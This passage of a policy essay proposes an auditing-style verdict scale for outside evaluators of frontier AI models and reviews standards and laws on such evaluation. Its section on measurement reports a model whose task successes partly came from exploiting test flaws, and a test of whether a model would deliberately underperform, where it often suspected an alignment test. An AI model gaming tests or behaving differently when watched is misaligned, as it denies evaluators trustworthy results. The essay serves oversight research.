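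Evaluators have already agreed on some minimum conditions in AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which METR, SecureBio, RAND and others founded in December 2025. According to Brundage and colleagues, AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, bars payment that depends on the results, and protects evaluators' freedom to choose their methods. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, says it applies it by stating in its public reports when it thinks it had too little access to judge a model properly, and whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions. These disclosures are useful for describing the limits of an evaluation, but they don't provide a scale of verdicts.

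Industry guidance focuses on what evaluators should test and how. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm a developer's claims, make the methods more independent and add expertise. "Confirm" suggests a favorable result, and a standard form of dissent would give evaluators an equally clear word for an unfavorable one.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators state which claim they tested, which version of the system they used, how much computing effort they allowed, and how they checked that the result was valid. An auditor needs similar information before choosing an opinion, but OpenAI does not propose grades of opinion.

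The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) is a group of government institutes from nine countries and the EU. Its guidance of July 2026 covers automated tests of language models, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). The members have also discussed report templates, but the UK AI Security Institute lists how flexible these should be as an open question for the network, because evaluations vary so much. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends disclosing as much as possible by default, so that readers can judge an evaluation's quality and limits.

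In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) come closer to a grading system. They borrow a report template from business accounting and add a "maturity matrix", a rubric for rating how well an organisation built and runs an AI system. They tried it on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. Evaluators use the matrix to rate the system against good practice, but not to record whether they agree with a claim made by the developer.

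### What an evaluator should conclude from refused access

Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should make "adverse inferences" if a company refuses access without adequate justification, and they cite ISA 705 and AS 3105 as established practice. Neither standard tells auditors to assume that withheld evidence would have hurt whoever withheld it, which is what an adverse inference means in law.

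Under the PCAOB's AS 3105, an auditor ordinarily issues a disclaimer when the client significantly limits the audit. An adverse opinion would require evidence of a misstatement. ISA 705 also does not allow an adverse opinion for missing evidence.

The standards support a weaker version of the claim. The PCAOB treats restrictions imposed by the client more severely than those caused by circumstances, and ISA 705 notes that a restriction by management may affect the auditor's view of the risk of fraud. The SEC rejects disclaimers too, so a US public company gains little by hiding the evidence.

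An AI company faces no such rejection. It might well prefer a conclusion of "unable to conclude" to one of "disagree", and could get it by refusing the evaluator access. Brundage and colleagues are right that a refusal should have negative consequences for the company, but an evaluator who reports a danger without having found one will lose credibility. A better rule would be for the evaluator to state prominently what access the company refused, and let customers, insurers and regulators draw the adverse inference themselves.

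### An illustrative scale

The following scale adapts the auditors' grades to claims about AI safety. No organisation uses it.

| Grade | Meaning | Closest audit opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | The evidence supports the company's claim | Unqualified |
| Agree except for | The claim is true apart from a stated exception that does not undermine the rest | Qualified |
| Disagree | The claim as a whole is wrong | Adverse |
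| Unable to conclude | The evaluator lacks the evidence to judge, and states whether the company refused it | Disclaimer |

An evaluator can add a warning to any grade, as an auditor can add a going-concern paragraph to a clean opinion. The warning means the evaluator thinks the verdict will probably stop being valid within six months. The fixed period and the definition of "probably" as more likely than not make the warning more precise than an auditor's "substantial doubt".

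The evaluator also judges separately whether the company's own evidence was adequate. Two auditing rules apply directly. An evaluator who has found a claim to be false may not report "unable to conclude" instead, and an exception must describe what might be wrong with the system, not just the tests the evaluator could not run.

### One evaluation, several verdicts

A hypothetical company sells an AI model in ten languages. It also sells a special version to security firms it has vetted. The company claims that in every language and in both versions, the model gives useful help with fewer than 1% of requests to break into someone else's computer.

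The company tested 100 such requests in English, and the model refused them all. But if the model helped with 1% of requests, each independent of the others, it would still refuse all 100 about 37% of the time (0.99^100). The company also tested only one language and one version of the model. Its evidence is therefore inadequate, even if the claim is true.

The evaluator therefore runs 1,000 requests in each language on the ordinary version, and the same number on the special version.

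| What the evaluator finds | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|
| The model helps with no more than 3 requests in 1,000 in any test | Agree |
| It helps with 60 in 1,000 on the special version in every language, and no more than 3 elsewhere | Agree except for the special version |
| It helps with 60 in 1,000 in one language on the ordinary version, and no more than 3 elsewhere | Disagree |
| The company does not allow any tests of its current models | Unable to conclude, because the company refused access |

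The third result is more serious than the second, even though it concerns only one language out of ten, because anyone can translate a request into the weak language, whereas only the security firms can use the special version. An error in a company's accounts does not spread, and a reader who knows the amount can correct for it. But attackers look for the weakest point in a safeguard, so one gap can defeat the whole of it. AI evaluators would therefore have to define "pervasive" by who can exploit a failure as well as by how many tests it affects.

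Suppose instead that the company allows every test of the ordinary version, which passes, but refuses access to the special one. An evaluator following ISA 705 might agree with the company's claim except for possible failures in the special version. Under the PCAOB's stricter rule, the evaluator would probably be unable to conclude. As with the furniture chain's warehouse, the stricter verdict makes it harder for the company to hide a known problem behind an exception.

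However, the stricter verdict would hide a useful finding about the version most people use. The evaluator could instead split the claim and write "agree" for the ordinary version and "unable to conclude" for the special one. This resembles the piecemeal opinions that the PCAOB bans, but the evaluator could keep the favorable verdict from overshadowing the other by putting the worse one first and stating that the company's original claim remains unconfirmed.

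Finally, suppose the model passes every test, but the company plans to let it run programs on its own from March. The evaluator has seen the safeguards fail in early trials of this feature, so the right verdict is "agree" with a warning. The evaluator should name the planned feature and the trial failures in the warning. As in a going-concern paragraph, readers would learn very little from conditional wording such as "unless the company adds new features".

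### Where the comparison with auditing breaks down

AI evaluators have no equivalent of GAAP. According to Brundage and colleagues, frontier AI auditing lacks generally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria. An evaluator can still judge whether a company's claim is true, as in the example, but then the company chooses what is tested. A careful company that makes a precise, ambitious claim might get "disagree", while a careless one that promises only "appropriate safeguards" gets "agree". Evaluators can print the claim beside the grade and refuse to grade vague claims. That would keep the grades from misleading readers, but they would still be a poor way to compare companies until the companies make similar claims.

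There is no agreed materiality threshold either, and technical choices can change a result greatly. OpenAI reports that METR tested GPT-5.4 to estimate the longest task it could complete, measured by how long the task would take a person. The first estimate was about 13 hours. It fell to about six after people reviewed the model's work and excluded successes that came from exploiting flaws in the tests. In a UK AI Security Institute test, raising the limit on how much text models could process from 10 million to 100 million tokens (pieces of words) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the higher limit. Two competent evaluators could therefore give the same model different grades, and a company could argue for the milder one.

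A model may also behave differently when it suspects a test. Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in deception, tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when a high score might lead its developers to restrict it. The model answered correctly, but in 52% of these cases its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its alignment. OpenAI cites the result as a reason for caution. An evaluator might agree that the model passed but doubt that the test was valid, which is another reason to judge the claim and the evidence separately.

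These difficulties are a reason not to grade every AI risk now, but evaluators could begin with narrow claims that they can measure, such as how often a safeguard fails under a stated kind of attack. They could wait to grade broader claims, such as whether a model poses a low risk of catastrophe, until they have agreed on criteria. This approach could leave the most serious risks ungraded, because they may be the hardest to measure, and readers may take good grades on narrow claims to mean that the risk of catastrophe is low.

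A company's accounts describe a year that has ended, but AI companies keep changing their products. Fathom, which promotes independent oversight of AI, points out in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that a system that passed last month may behave differently today. Brundage and colleagues propose that each conclusion should specify the model version, safety settings and form of release it covers, and should lapse when one of them changes materially. Nobody has settled how large a change must be to count as material. Expiry also differs from a warning that the evaluator expects trouble, because a conclusion can expire after a harmless update.

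No regulator automatically rejects a bad AI evaluation report the way the SEC rejects an adverse opinion. This could make evaluators more willing to use the negative grades, because "agree except for" would not cut a company off from its investors. But it also means a company can ignore the grade or keep it from the public. Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 require assessors to get the company's written approval before they publish. OpenAI said it reviews their work for confidentiality and factual accuracy. SecureBio, which has published its own reports on OpenAI models, says developers have no authority to redact its results to hide unfavorable findings.

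The right to publish matters more than the wording of the grades. Suppose evaluators complete 20 evaluations and disagree with the company in five. If companies block publication of four of those five, the public sees 15 favorable verdicts out of 16, or 94%, when the true figure is 75%. A standard scale would then make the industry look safer than free-form reports would, because readers would assume that evaluators had used the negative grades whenever they were warranted. Preventing this would require a contractual right for evaluators to publish at least the grade, and a public register of evaluations that have begun.

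An evaluator who publishes "disagree" might also face a lawsuit from the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice. Fixed grades would also help, since an evaluator could point to the rule that required the verdict.

### What the law requires

Current rules in the EU, California and New York do not prescribe a scale of verdicts for outside evaluators of frontier models.

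The EU goes furthest in requiring the evaluations themselves. Developers can show that they meet their duties under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, by following a voluntary code of practice. Companies that sign its safety chapter must have independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that the company must document external evaluations in a report on the model. That report goes to the EU's AI Office, so the public may never see the evaluator's objections. Meta had not signed the code as of January 2026.

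California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. The report must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law does not require a company to hire an evaluator or to publish the evaluator's own conclusions. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows California's approach. A federal executive order of June 2026 created a framework for the government to test frontier models, but companies take part voluntarily.

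A draft EU rule on evaluations under the AI Act may give regulators more power to check a favorable verdict. It would let the European Commission demand access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) and the computers it runs on, along with any other access the developer gives its own employees. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risks, supported this in an April comment because testers who can only send a model questions may miss some serious risks. With such access, the Commission could repeat an evaluator's tests and check whether an "agree" was justified.
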